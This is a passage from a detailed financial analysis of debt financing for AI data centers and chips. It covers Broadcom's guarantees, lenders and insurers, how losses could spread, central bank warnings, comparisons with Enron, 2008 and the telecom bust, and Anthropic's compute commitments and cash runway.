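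Broadcom could probably survive a $42 billion loss. That is about nine months of free cash flow at the rate of the quarter to 2 August, and nearly half of the $87.7 billion of shareholders' equity on its May balance sheet. 김 (2026), in *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다*, reports that Wall Street analysts saw the risk from the October guarantee as real but slight. That view is reasonable for one guarantee of about $43 billion, but it is harder to defend for $370 billion of financing, because the same few AI labs would be the tenants in most of the vehicles and could get into financial trouble at the same time.

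This $42 billion is a modelled loss across many future deals. It is unrelated to Broadcom's loan to Anthropic and the October vehicle's senior debt, although each is about that size.

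## Who holds the debt, and how losses could spread

Most lenders to these vehicles invest other people's money. Bond funds, private-credit funds and life insurers hold much of the debt, so a large enough loss would reach savers, future pensioners and insurance policyholders, few of whom will know that they have helped pay for an AI data center.

### Funds, insurers and banks

Nobody publishes a full list of who holds this debt. In his Chicago Booth article, Hepp estimates the size of each part of the AI debt market, including the bonds that the big technology companies issue in their own names:

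| Type of debt | Estimated size | Main holders |
|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies' own bonds | $520 billion | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds |
| Loans for data centers and other projects | $250 billion | Banks, private lenders |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Funds that invest for pension plans and endowments |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Insurers, pension funds |
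| Loans secured on chips | $35 billion | Private-credit funds, among others |

These add up to almost $1.1 trillion, but the private-credit figure is Hepp's own estimate, and he thinks supplier financing can't be measured reliably. A single deal can also change these figures substantially. The October Broadcom vehicle, at $63 billion, is almost a third as large as his estimate for all private credit.

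Life insurers matter here because Apollo owns Athene, a large seller of annuities, and Blackstone invests for several others. An annuity customer pays a sum now in return for income later, so the insurer wants safe debt that pays more than it has promised the customer. Regulators also let insurers hold less capital against investment-grade debt. Broadcom's guarantee therefore makes the senior notes much easier for an insurer to own than an unguaranteed claim on Anthropic's rent.

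The amount of the June vehicle's debt that these insurers hold is not public. Quartz reported that Apollo passed about half of the debt to others, but how Athene and Apollo's funds split the rest is unknown. The insurers' share matters because insurers have little capital relative to their investments. An insurer that has $100 of investments and owes policyholders $92 has $8 of capital, so a 2% loss on the investments would use up a quarter of it.

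More is known about CoreWeave's lenders. Schmedders names Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and CDPQ, a Canadian pension manager, among the investors in CoreWeave's $7.5 billion loan from 2024. Ordinary savers are also exposed through mutual funds. In August 2026, one Fidelity fund had more than 1.6% of its portfolio in CoreWeave's bonds, about $40 million at face value.

Banks mostly hold senior debt, so other investors take losses first. But they also carry debt they meant to sell. Banks had lent billions of dollars for data centers linked to Oracle, the cloud company, and some struggled to pass the loans on, according to a July Bloomberg article (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The banks behind the October Broadcom vehicle face the same risk until they sell the planned $21 billion of bonds.

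### Pimco's purchase and sale

The bond manager Pimco, which invests $2.3 trillion, bought about $18 billion of the Louisiana bonds in October 2025, about two-thirds of the issue. Within about a week, it had sold more than $1 billion of them at prices above 110% of face value, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta's data center debt* (2025).

In April 2026 Pimco put another $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data center in Michigan. By late October it had cut both that position and its position in Meta-linked Louisiana bonds by about half, selling roughly $14 billion in all. *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌* (杨), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, gives the fullest account. Pimco had bought both sets of bonds well below their official issue price and sold while prices were high. The Michigan bonds later fell from an issue price of 98.7 to about 88. The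 Louisiana bonds also fell, and debt linked to Broadcom traded at about 96.

Pimco's sales moved the risk on those bonds to other investors, most of whom are unknown, but Pimco remained one of the largest holders of both issues. An $18 billion position in one borrower's bonds is uncomfortably large even for Pimco, and selling part of it at a profit would have made sense whatever Pimco thought of AI. The sales therefore do not show that it expects Meta or Oracle to default.

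Pimco turned down the Broadcom debt for Anthropic's chips, an $11 billion junk bond from the Japanese investor SoftBank, and a loan for an Oracle-linked data center in New Mexico. But it took $4 billion of a large SpaceX financing, so it seems to be choosing among AI borrowers rather than leaving the market.

The vehicles also depend on a few very large lenders. When Bank of America first tried to finance the Michigan data center, other investors showed interest in shorter and cheaper debt, but the timing did not work. Months later the bank accepted a private deal on Pimco's terms. If one or two managers of Pimco's size stop buying, the next vehicle will probably have to pay more to borrow, even if no tenant has missed a payment.

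### Separate vehicles, the same few companies

An investor can own debt from several vehicles and still depend on one company. The table adds up the larger debts already described, including money the borrowers have yet to draw:

| Company whose payments support the debt | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Both Broadcom vehicles and five Fluidstack sites | about $113 billion |
| Meta | Louisiana and El Paso bonds, CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan | about $48 billion |
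| SpaceX | Valor vehicle's debt, the December lease | about $47 billion |

Even these three groups overlap. Anthropic may provide about half the revenue of SpaceX's AI business, so Anthropic's failure would also weaken SpaceX, though SpaceX has other income from rockets and Starlink.

Suppose an investor holds ten loans, each with a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance that at least five loans default is about one in 16,000. If all ten loans depend on the same tenant, the chance that all ten default is one in 20. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the investor could plausibly lose everything only in the second.

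Hepp gives the example of an institution that owns a technology company's shares, a data-center fund, a private-credit fund that lends to computing companies, and a stake in an insurer that holds infrastructure debt. The institution would report these as four kinds of investment, but all four would lose value if demand for AI computing fell. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares of listed data-center landlords, which used to move about half as much as the US stock market, now move about one for one with it. Pension funds that bought data centers as a steady alternative to shares are getting less protection than they expected.

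Rating agencies have already shown how one company's troubles can reach several vehicles. On 30 October 2026, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative but kept the company's rating at AA-. *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks* (Estrada, 2026) reports that S&P expects Meta to spend $132 billion more from 2026 to 2028 than its operations bring in. S&P also warned that Meta's leverage, about 0.1 times in 2025, could pass 1.0 times, the limit for its current rating, as early as 2027. Most of the increase comes from leasing data centers, which S&P counts as debt even if it stays off Meta's balance sheet.

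S&P then made the same change for the vehicles that finance the Louisiana and El Paso campuses, because both vehicles rely on Meta's rent and guarantees. Meta disputes the pessimism and says its AI spending is already producing better returns for advertisers.

The immediate danger to bondholders is small. A negative outlook means S&P could lower Meta's rating within two years, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). Meta would still be firmly investment grade one notch lower. If S&P made that cut and kept the Louisiana bonds one notch below Meta, the bonds would fall from A+ to A. Most holders could keep them, though they would probably lose some value.

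A downgrade of Broadcom could spread losses in the same way. Moody's has warned about Broadcom issuing large guarantees in quick succession. The first two cover up to about $72.5 billion. If the guarantees lowered Broadcom's rating, the senior debt of both vehicles could lose value even while Anthropic was still paying its rent in full.

### A fall in value without a default

Schmedders argues that the large technology companies could do widespread damage just by spending less. Investors would expect fewer future customers for data centers and chips, and could mark down shares, bonds and private loans at the same time. Lenders might then refuse to finance new projects or refinance old ones, which would deepen the slowdown even if every tenant kept paying.

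Bondholders can lose money without a default. A fall from 110 back to 100 would cut the Louisiana bonds' market value by about $2.7 billion, even if Meta met every obligation. Investors who bought the Michigan bonds at issue and still held them in late October had a paper loss of about 11%.

An insurer that keeps its bonds until they mature can wait for prices to recover. A fund whose investors withdraw their money may have to sell, and it will tend to sell whatever it can find buyers for, including bonds unrelated to AI. Private loans rarely trade, so their reported values would fall later and more slowly.

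The argument is strongest for borrowers that need new money soon. One of CoreWeave's loans outlasts the customer contracts behind it. The company earned about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, and if Microsoft cut back its plans, CoreWeave could find it hard to replace those contracts. The Louisiana bonds, by contrast, need no refinancing before 2049.

A spending cut could even help some lenders. S&P is worried about Meta's heavy spending, and a cut would leave the company with more cash for rent and guarantees. Schmedders blames the fall in AI bond prices on the enormous amount of new debt, and a cut would also reduce borrowing. If Meta cut spending because investors demanded it, the price of its existing bonds might rise. The price would be more likely to fall if Meta made the cut because its AI products did not earn enough, since lenders would then expect it to give up buildings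 in 2033.

### What the central banks have counted

Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports on the bank's November 2026 financial stability review. The bank found that eight companies, including Meta, Broadcom and Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. A day before the review, the US Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, using a different method.

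These totals cover much more than the vehicles. The two Meta and two Broadcom vehicles together have about $137 billion of debt, a little over 3% of the ECB's figure. The Federal Reserve's total includes leases that haven't started and contracts to pay for computing whether or not the customer uses it, and the ECB's probably does too. Such totals can count the same computing twice. If Anthropic promises to pay Google for computing and Google promises to pay a landlord for the building, both promises are counted, even though Google may use Anthropic's money to pay the landlord.

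The ECB lists five similarities to 2008: obligations that work like debt but do not appear as debt, revenue that circles back to whoever financed it, credit ratings that investors may not trust, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, and borrowing that builds up outside banks. If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects companies to gradually recognize the full debt on their balance sheets, which would raise their leverage and lower their ratings.

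The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds more weakness among funds and other non-bank investors than among banks, whose capital ratios it describes as high. European investors are exposed partly because technology companies now sell bonds in euros to pay for AI, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

Six months earlier, the ECB was less worried about private credit. According to Newsquawk's *ECB Financial Stability Review*, the ECB found that euro-area institutions had limited direct exposure and that private credit alone was unlikely to threaten the financial system. The ECB added that insurers and pension funds could lose more if trouble spread to shares and riskier bonds. The two reviews are compatible, because the ECB's main worry in November was that many investments would lose value at the same time.

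### The case that losses would stay contained

Defenders of the financing point out that Meta, Microsoft and Google earn large profits outside AI and sign contracts that oblige them to pay rent even if their AI products disappoint or their share prices fall. The lenders also have claims on assets that companies want to use now. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said in October that bubbles usually involve building first and waiting for demand, whereas AI companies worry about keeping up with demand they already have. Blackstone lends to these vehicles, so Gray has an interest in that view, but most of the rental evidence for 2026 supports it.

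The debt has become safer in one respect. Advait Arun, who had warned in 2025 that many data-center loans would need refinancing at about the same time, told PREA Quarterly in mid-2026 that this danger had receded. In some newer deals, one long loan covers both construction and the life of the building, and the tenant pays for cost overruns and starts paying rent even if the power connection is late.

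Hepp's stress test also points to limited damage. He calculates that in a severe fall, AI-linked shares could lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, while lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion, at most about 13% of the debt in his table. Private-credit funds would take the first losses, and they rely much less on short-term borrowing than banks did in 2008. He expects a series of delayed projects, restructurings and lower valuations over months or years, not a sudden collapse.

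Van Nieuwerburgh likewise considers it "premature to conclude" that AI infrastructure poses systemic risk of the kind seen in past credit booms. He thinks strong demand and well-funded tenants could sustain cash flows, and asks under what conditions the risk could become systemic.

This case is convincing for Meta's vehicles and weaker for Anthropic's. Anthropic has no older business to pay its rent if demand for AI falls, which is why the lenders wanted Broadcom's guarantee. Contracts also vary in strength. Hepp notes that a ten-year contract offers little protection if the customer can cancel it on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX allows that.

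The largest buyer of the Louisiana bonds sold half its position in about a year, so the claim that long-term investors hold the debt also needs qualifying. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, before either Broadcom vehicle existed, and the later deals have increased both the amount of debt and its dependence on a few companies. But this does not show that a default would endanger the wider financial system, and Hepp's estimate suggests that lenders as a group could absorb one.

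### Enron's partnerships

Enron, a US energy trader, used vehicles to keep debts and losses out of its accounts before it went bankrupt in December 2001. Under the rules of the time, a company could often leave such a vehicle out of its accounts if outsiders had put in equity worth at least 3% of the vehicle's assets. The June Broadcom vehicle's reported equity is about 2.3%. Some of Enron's vehicles also relied on Enron's own shares to cover losses, so their protection shrank as Enron weakened. Broadcom's guarantee has a milder form of that problem, since an AI slump would hurt Broadcom too.

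The comparison with Enron fails because Enron's finance chief ran some of its vehicles and profited from them, and the company misled investors about what they did. Independent firms manage the Meta and Broadcom vehicles, which finance real equipment and buildings, and both companies have disclosed the most they could lose. Valor's vehicle is a little more like Enron's because Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board, but SpaceX disclosed the connection and reports the leases as borrowing.

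### The mortgage vehicles of 2008

Before 2008, banks set up structured investment vehicles, which bought mortgage securities and other long-term debt using loans they had to renew every few months. When lenders stopped renewing those loans, the vehicles needed cash at once. In December 2007, Citigroup took $49 billion of its vehicles' assets onto its balance sheet to prevent forced sales, although it had no contractual duty to rescue them.

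That run could not happen in the same way at the Louisiana campus or in the June Broadcom vehicle, because their lenders cannot demand early repayment just because they are nervous. Arun also points out that homeowners are not at risk this time and that the market for securities backed by data centers is small. But each AI vehicle has only one tenant, so its lenders lack the diversification that a mortgage security got from containing loans to thousands of households.

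Hepp finds a closer match in the bond insurers, companies that guaranteed mortgage securities for a fee. Their guarantees gave many securities a top rating, and when the insurers weakened, those securities lost value together. Broadcom's guarantee supports the senior debt of two vehicles in much the same way. But the insurers had guaranteed many times their own capital and had little other income. The most Broadcom could owe on its first two guarantees is less than its $87.7 billion of shareholders' equity, and it also has a large business. Broadcom would resemble the insurers more if it guaranteed most of the platform's planned 20 gigawatts.

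### Telecom suppliers around 2000

Telecom is the best of the three comparisons. In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to new telephone companies, which used the money to buy the lenders' equipment. Sales looked strong until the customers ran out of cash, and the suppliers then lost both the loans and the future orders. Broadcom's loan to Anthropic is the same kind of lending, and its guarantees expose it to both losses.

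The AI buildout is also much larger than the telecom buildout was. Van Nieuwerburgh puts telecom and fiber investment at about 0.8% of US economic output a year between 1996 and 2003, compared with a projected 2.8% for AI between 2025 and 2032. That would exceed even the 2.4% for railroads.

Two differences favor today's lenders. Many of the telephone companies had few customers, and much of their fiber lay unused for years, whereas Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in one quarter and is short of computing power. In the Broadcom vehicles, outside investors take losses before Broadcom does.

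But chips are worse collateral than fiber. Fiber networks became indispensable, as Hepp notes, even though many of the companies that built them went bankrupt and their lenders lost money. Whoever bought the cable cheaply could wait a decade for traffic to grow. A lender that repossesses TPUs in a slump has only a few years before newer chips make them nearly worthless, so even a full recovery in demand could come too late to repay the loan. Meta's lenders could wait longer because their money went into buildings and power connections.

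## What the arrangements risk for AI labs

An AI lab that cannot pay its rent can lose the computers its business runs on, and its lenders lose money. Long before that, the lab may be paying for computers its customers no longer need. Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence of how serious these risks are, because the company had to describe its commitments to potential shareholders.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the sale had closed. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, an amended prospectus from November, described a sale of 825 million shares, but Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1,127 million at $83 each. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from this sale and another $26 billion from seven chip and cloud companies that bought shares privately. (The $81.3 billion that CBS News reported leaves out the extra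 shares that the underwriters bought.) Together with the $131 billion it already held, the proceeds should give Anthropic almost $250 billion before fees.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, based on the amendment of 10 November. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

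Other reports give much lower totals. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* relies on a confidential draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) add up different parts of the first public version.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
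| 29 September | at least $518 billion | Spending with six partners over ten years |
| 26 October | at least $475 billion | Computing bought from cloud companies, by Kahn's count |
| 26 October | up to $750 billion | The same purchases plus leases of chips |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for later TPU capacity, by Forlini's count |
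| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

Some of the increase is new spending. For example, Anthropic's minimum payment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first public version and the first amendment. But most of the increase probably comes from differences in what each count includes. Anthropic's total already includes the $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun on 30 June, so adding them would count them twice.

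Anthropic's total also leaves out contracts for capacity that has no fixed price yet. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that the company estimates these contracts at $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

Some of Anthropic's commitments are conditional. The firmest is $276.2 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. Anthropic can end these three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The five-year TPU lease adds $125.2 billion, and Forlini reports that this figure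 excludes interest, so the rent may be higher.

Of the 2 November total, $213.8 billion depends on conditions that the parties have yet to meet, or comes with a right to terminate. Some suppliers, for instance, still need financing, a site or permits. Subtracting the $213.8 billion gives an upper estimate of about $680 billion. Anthropic would therefore owe somewhere between $400 billion and $680 billion even if it needed much less computing.

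Its contracts with SpaceX are the easiest to leave. They cover up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based computing into 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

### Fixed rent and customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of what Anthropic has to pay in the 12 months after September.

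Fixed costs help a company while it is growing. Zinner calculates that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. Much of the improvement came from selling more with capacity it had already committed to buy. But if a lab has $100 in revenue and has committed to spend $55 on computing, a 30% fall in sales raises computing from 55% of revenue to 79%. A 30% price cut would do the same unless customers responded by using more.

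So far, customers have mostly bought more. Those Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, according to figures Rijo reports. Anthropic also offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which passes some of the risk to them. But Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and it told investors it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

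Fixed rent also makes it more expensive to slow down for safety reasons. Anthropic warned in its November amendment that it may "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. If the extra precautions delayed a new model, Anthropic would still owe the rent. It could use the idle training computers to serve existing customers, but it would recover the cost only if those customers wanted that much more computing power.

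### If revenue stops growing and the rent does not

A rough calculation shows how long Anthropic's cash might last. Suppose it starts in October 2026 with $250 billion and pays the $70.7 billion due in the first year. It then pays the other $381 billion due by the end of 2030 at an even rate, about $117 billion a year. Suppose also that costs other than computing take a quarter of revenue, slightly more than the first-half figures imply. Each year, then,

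change in cash = 0.75 × revenue − payments for computing.

Anthropic takes on no new commitments, cancels none and borrows nothing. The table shows its cash at the end of each September (in billions of dollars):

| Revenue | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in the first year, then $160 billion a year | 254 | 257 | 260 | 263 |
| $68 billion a year, the third-quarter pace | 230 | 164 | 98 | 32 |
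| $68 billion in the first year, then $34 billion a year | 230 | 139 | 47 | runs out around April |

To cover its payments out of revenue, Anthropic would need about $94 billion in the first year and $156 billion a year after that, which is more than twice its third-quarter revenue pace. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and three more quarters of such growth would be enough. Even if growth stopped, Anthropic could keep paying until about the end of 2030. Without the $117.6 billion from the share sales, it would run out of money in the middle of 2029.

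In the worst case, Anthropic would benefit greatly from its right to leave the SpaceX contracts. It expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is in place. If it stopped paying in October 2027 with two years left on the contracts, it would save about $74 billion, enough to keep it solvent until roughly the end of 2030 even if its revenue were cut in half.

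A real slump would probably be harder on Anthropic than this. Salaries and other costs would not fall as fast as revenue, and suppliers might ask for deposits once they saw its cash shrinking. Anthropic might renegotiate some contracts or rent out spare capacity, but other labs could be trying to do the same.

### Default clauses and the loss of the chips

Certain payment or performance defaults could make a substantial part of Anthropic's lease obligations due immediately, according to a warning in the prospectus reported in KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. A performance default is a breach other than a missed payment, so Anthropic could trigger such a clause while it still had money.

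Suppose the TPU lease starts in October 2027 and Anthropic pays $25 billion a year. Two years later, it would still owe $75 billion. In the worst case in the table, it would then have $47 billion of cash, enough to meet its regular payments for another six months. If a default made the whole $75 billion due, Anthropic could not pay it. Creditors want clauses that make the full balance due on default so they can claim it all at once instead of waiting while the tenant spends its remaining cash on other bills.

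The same default could also limit Anthropic's use of Broadcom's loan and let the owner of the racks take them back. Anthropic earned about $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. At that ratio, losing the June vehicle's racks, which rent for $8.2 billion a year, would put about $17 billion of annual revenue at risk. Anthropic could protect some of that revenue by moving customers' work to other machines and cutting back on research. But if revenue fell, Anthropic would have less money to pay its remaining suppliers.

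If Anthropic went bankrupt, a US court would normally stop the owner from taking the racks immediately, but to keep the lease Anthropic would have to make up the missed payments and continue paying rent. If the owner sold the racks, the buyer might be Google, one of Anthropic's competitors.

Losing one supplier's machines would hurt Anthropic less than it would hurt a lab that could run its models on only one kind of chip. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to divide its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic would still need spare capacity elsewhere, which it was short of in 2026.

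### Suppliers that are also lenders and shareholders

Broadcom was one of seven companies that bought Anthropic shares privately in November, along with Nvidia, AMD, Google, Microsoft, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Broadcom therefore no longer has to convert any notes to become a shareholder. It also supplies Anthropic's equipment, guarantees some of its rent and has agreed to lend it money.

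Shares give Broadcom a reason to help Anthropic survive, but its interests as a creditor are probably much larger. The seven companies paid $26 billion between them, while Broadcom's full loan and the maximum guarantees on the two vehicles come to about $115 billion. In a crisis, a creditor may prefer to take the racks while they are still worth something rather than wait for a recovery, as a shareholder usually would.

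Anthropic depends on the cloud companies in similar ways. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply it with computing power, own shares in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. The prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete with it.

Some of the money Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic comes with conditions. According to Zinner, Anthropic can request up to $20 billion from Google until December 2030 if it meets revenue targets and other conditions. Google can delay the money if Anthropic misses those revenue targets, so this funding is least dependable when Anthropic's sales are weak. The amount may have shrunk, because it falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic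 reaches agreed levels of computing capacity.

Anthropic also owes Amazon $6.2 billion in interest-free loans, which Amazon can choose to recover by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements. If Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion when the loans came due, it could keep that money and count it as repayment. Amazon could recover that $2 billion in full even if Anthropic were failing and other creditors got back only part of what they were owed. Anthropic would then lose expected income when it was already short of cash.

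### What Anthropic gets in return

Leasing gives Anthropic computing capacity without selling shares to pay for it. When it raised $65 billion in May 2026, investors valued the company at $965 billion. At that price, raising another $35 billion to buy the June vehicle's racks would have meant selling about 3.5% of the company. Anthropic could have managed that, so the benefit is modest for a single vehicle, but it is very large across all of the company's commitments, which total $900.9 billion, nearly eight times what it raised in its record share sales. Leasing also lets Anthropic keep its cash as a reserve, which would cover the rent for years in the stress case.

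Broadcom's support also lowers the cost of borrowing. The June vehicle pays about 6% interest on average. If it had paid 8.5%, the rate on its junior notes, on all $34.5 billion, interest in the first full year would have been almost $0.9 billion higher, and Anthropic's rent would have had to cover the difference.

Having too little capacity under long contracts can be expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It attributed this mainly to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations and $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the same computing had cost a third less under long contracts, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

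Leasing is also faster for an AI lab than building everything itself. Epoch AI points out that Fluidstack's five sites for Anthropic involve several developers in different power markets, each with a grid connection or permits that would take a newcomer years to obtain. The sites range from 168 to 430 megawatts and can be built at the same time. Anthropic would have needed far more staff and money to find and develop them all on its own.

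Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that if the company buys too little computing, it loses customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, its revenue may not cover the bill. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it sees only about a one-in-ten chance of growing more slowly. The rule is sensible, but a one-in-ten chance of a shortfall is still large for a company with commitments of this size. Amodei spoke before most of the current leases existed, so it is unclear whether they follow the same rule.

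### Whether money will limit the growth of computing

Epoch AI uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders then committed almost that much, $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centers. Anthropic could proceed without having the purchase price because lenders believed it would make the promised payments, and Broadcom and Google covered part of the risk.

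On this view, financing should get easier. Anthropic's revenue had grown more than fivefold by May 2026, so it could make larger commitments. Each vehicle also gives later lenders a contract to copy, a market price for comparison and, in time, a record of payments. If the early deals perform well, more institutions should be willing to lend at lower rates.

The evidence for the near term is good, but the argument depends on established companies being willing to share the risk, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A lab could have plenty of willing lenders and still be unable to borrow if Broadcom and Google had already guaranteed as much as they could afford. Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build facilities, and that without it they may deliver late, deliver less or not deliver at all.

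Epoch AI's argument is also more about whether labs can raise the money than whether they will be able to repay it. The easier it is to borrow, the less lenders will restrain a lab that is too optimistic about its own growth. Anthropic would then have to rely on its own forecasts to keep its commitments affordable.

### OpenAI and xAI

The three labs rely on different companies to make their payments credible:

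| Lab | What it owes | Who supports the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rent on TPUs, and minimum payments to cloud companies | Broadcom for the vehicles' chips, Google for Fluidstack's rent |
| xAI | Rent on Nvidia chips | SpaceX, its parent company |
| OpenAI | Payments to CoreWeave for computing, and possibly rent through the Broadcom platform | No outside guarantor identified for CoreWeave; probably Broadcom on the platform |

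SpaceX can use income from rockets and Starlink to pay for xAI's chips, and it raised $75 billion in a share sale in June. That makes xAI less likely than Anthropic to lose its computers because of a bad year in AI. However, SpaceX's other businesses are now exposed to xAI's results.

SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, its customer and competitor. In May, SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at one of the two sites where it rented computing to Anthropic, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). At the rate now planned, Anthropic would pay SpaceX roughly three times what SpaceX would owe in the first year of its December lease. Anthropic's right to leave protects Anthropic but is one of SpaceX's largest risks. SpaceX has the same right and could use it if it wanted the machines for Grok.

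CoreWeave is the borrower under its contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI is one step further removed from the debt. OpenAI can also cancel badly delayed orders, which gives it more freedom than a tenant who must pay rent whatever happens. But CoreWeave probably charges OpenAI more because lenders value OpenAI's contract less than Microsoft's.

Less is public about the leases OpenAI may sign through the Broadcom platform. If the $30 billion of debt that Broadcom reportedly plans to raise for OpenAI had the same terms as the June vehicle's debt, the rent would be about $7 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February 2026, so it could probably afford the rent, depending on its other commitments.

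OpenAI would then rely on the same guarantor, Broadcom, as its competitor Anthropic. If Anthropic defaulted and Broadcom had to pay, lenders might value Broadcom's next guarantee less, and OpenAI could face higher rent on new chips even if it had paid its bills on time.
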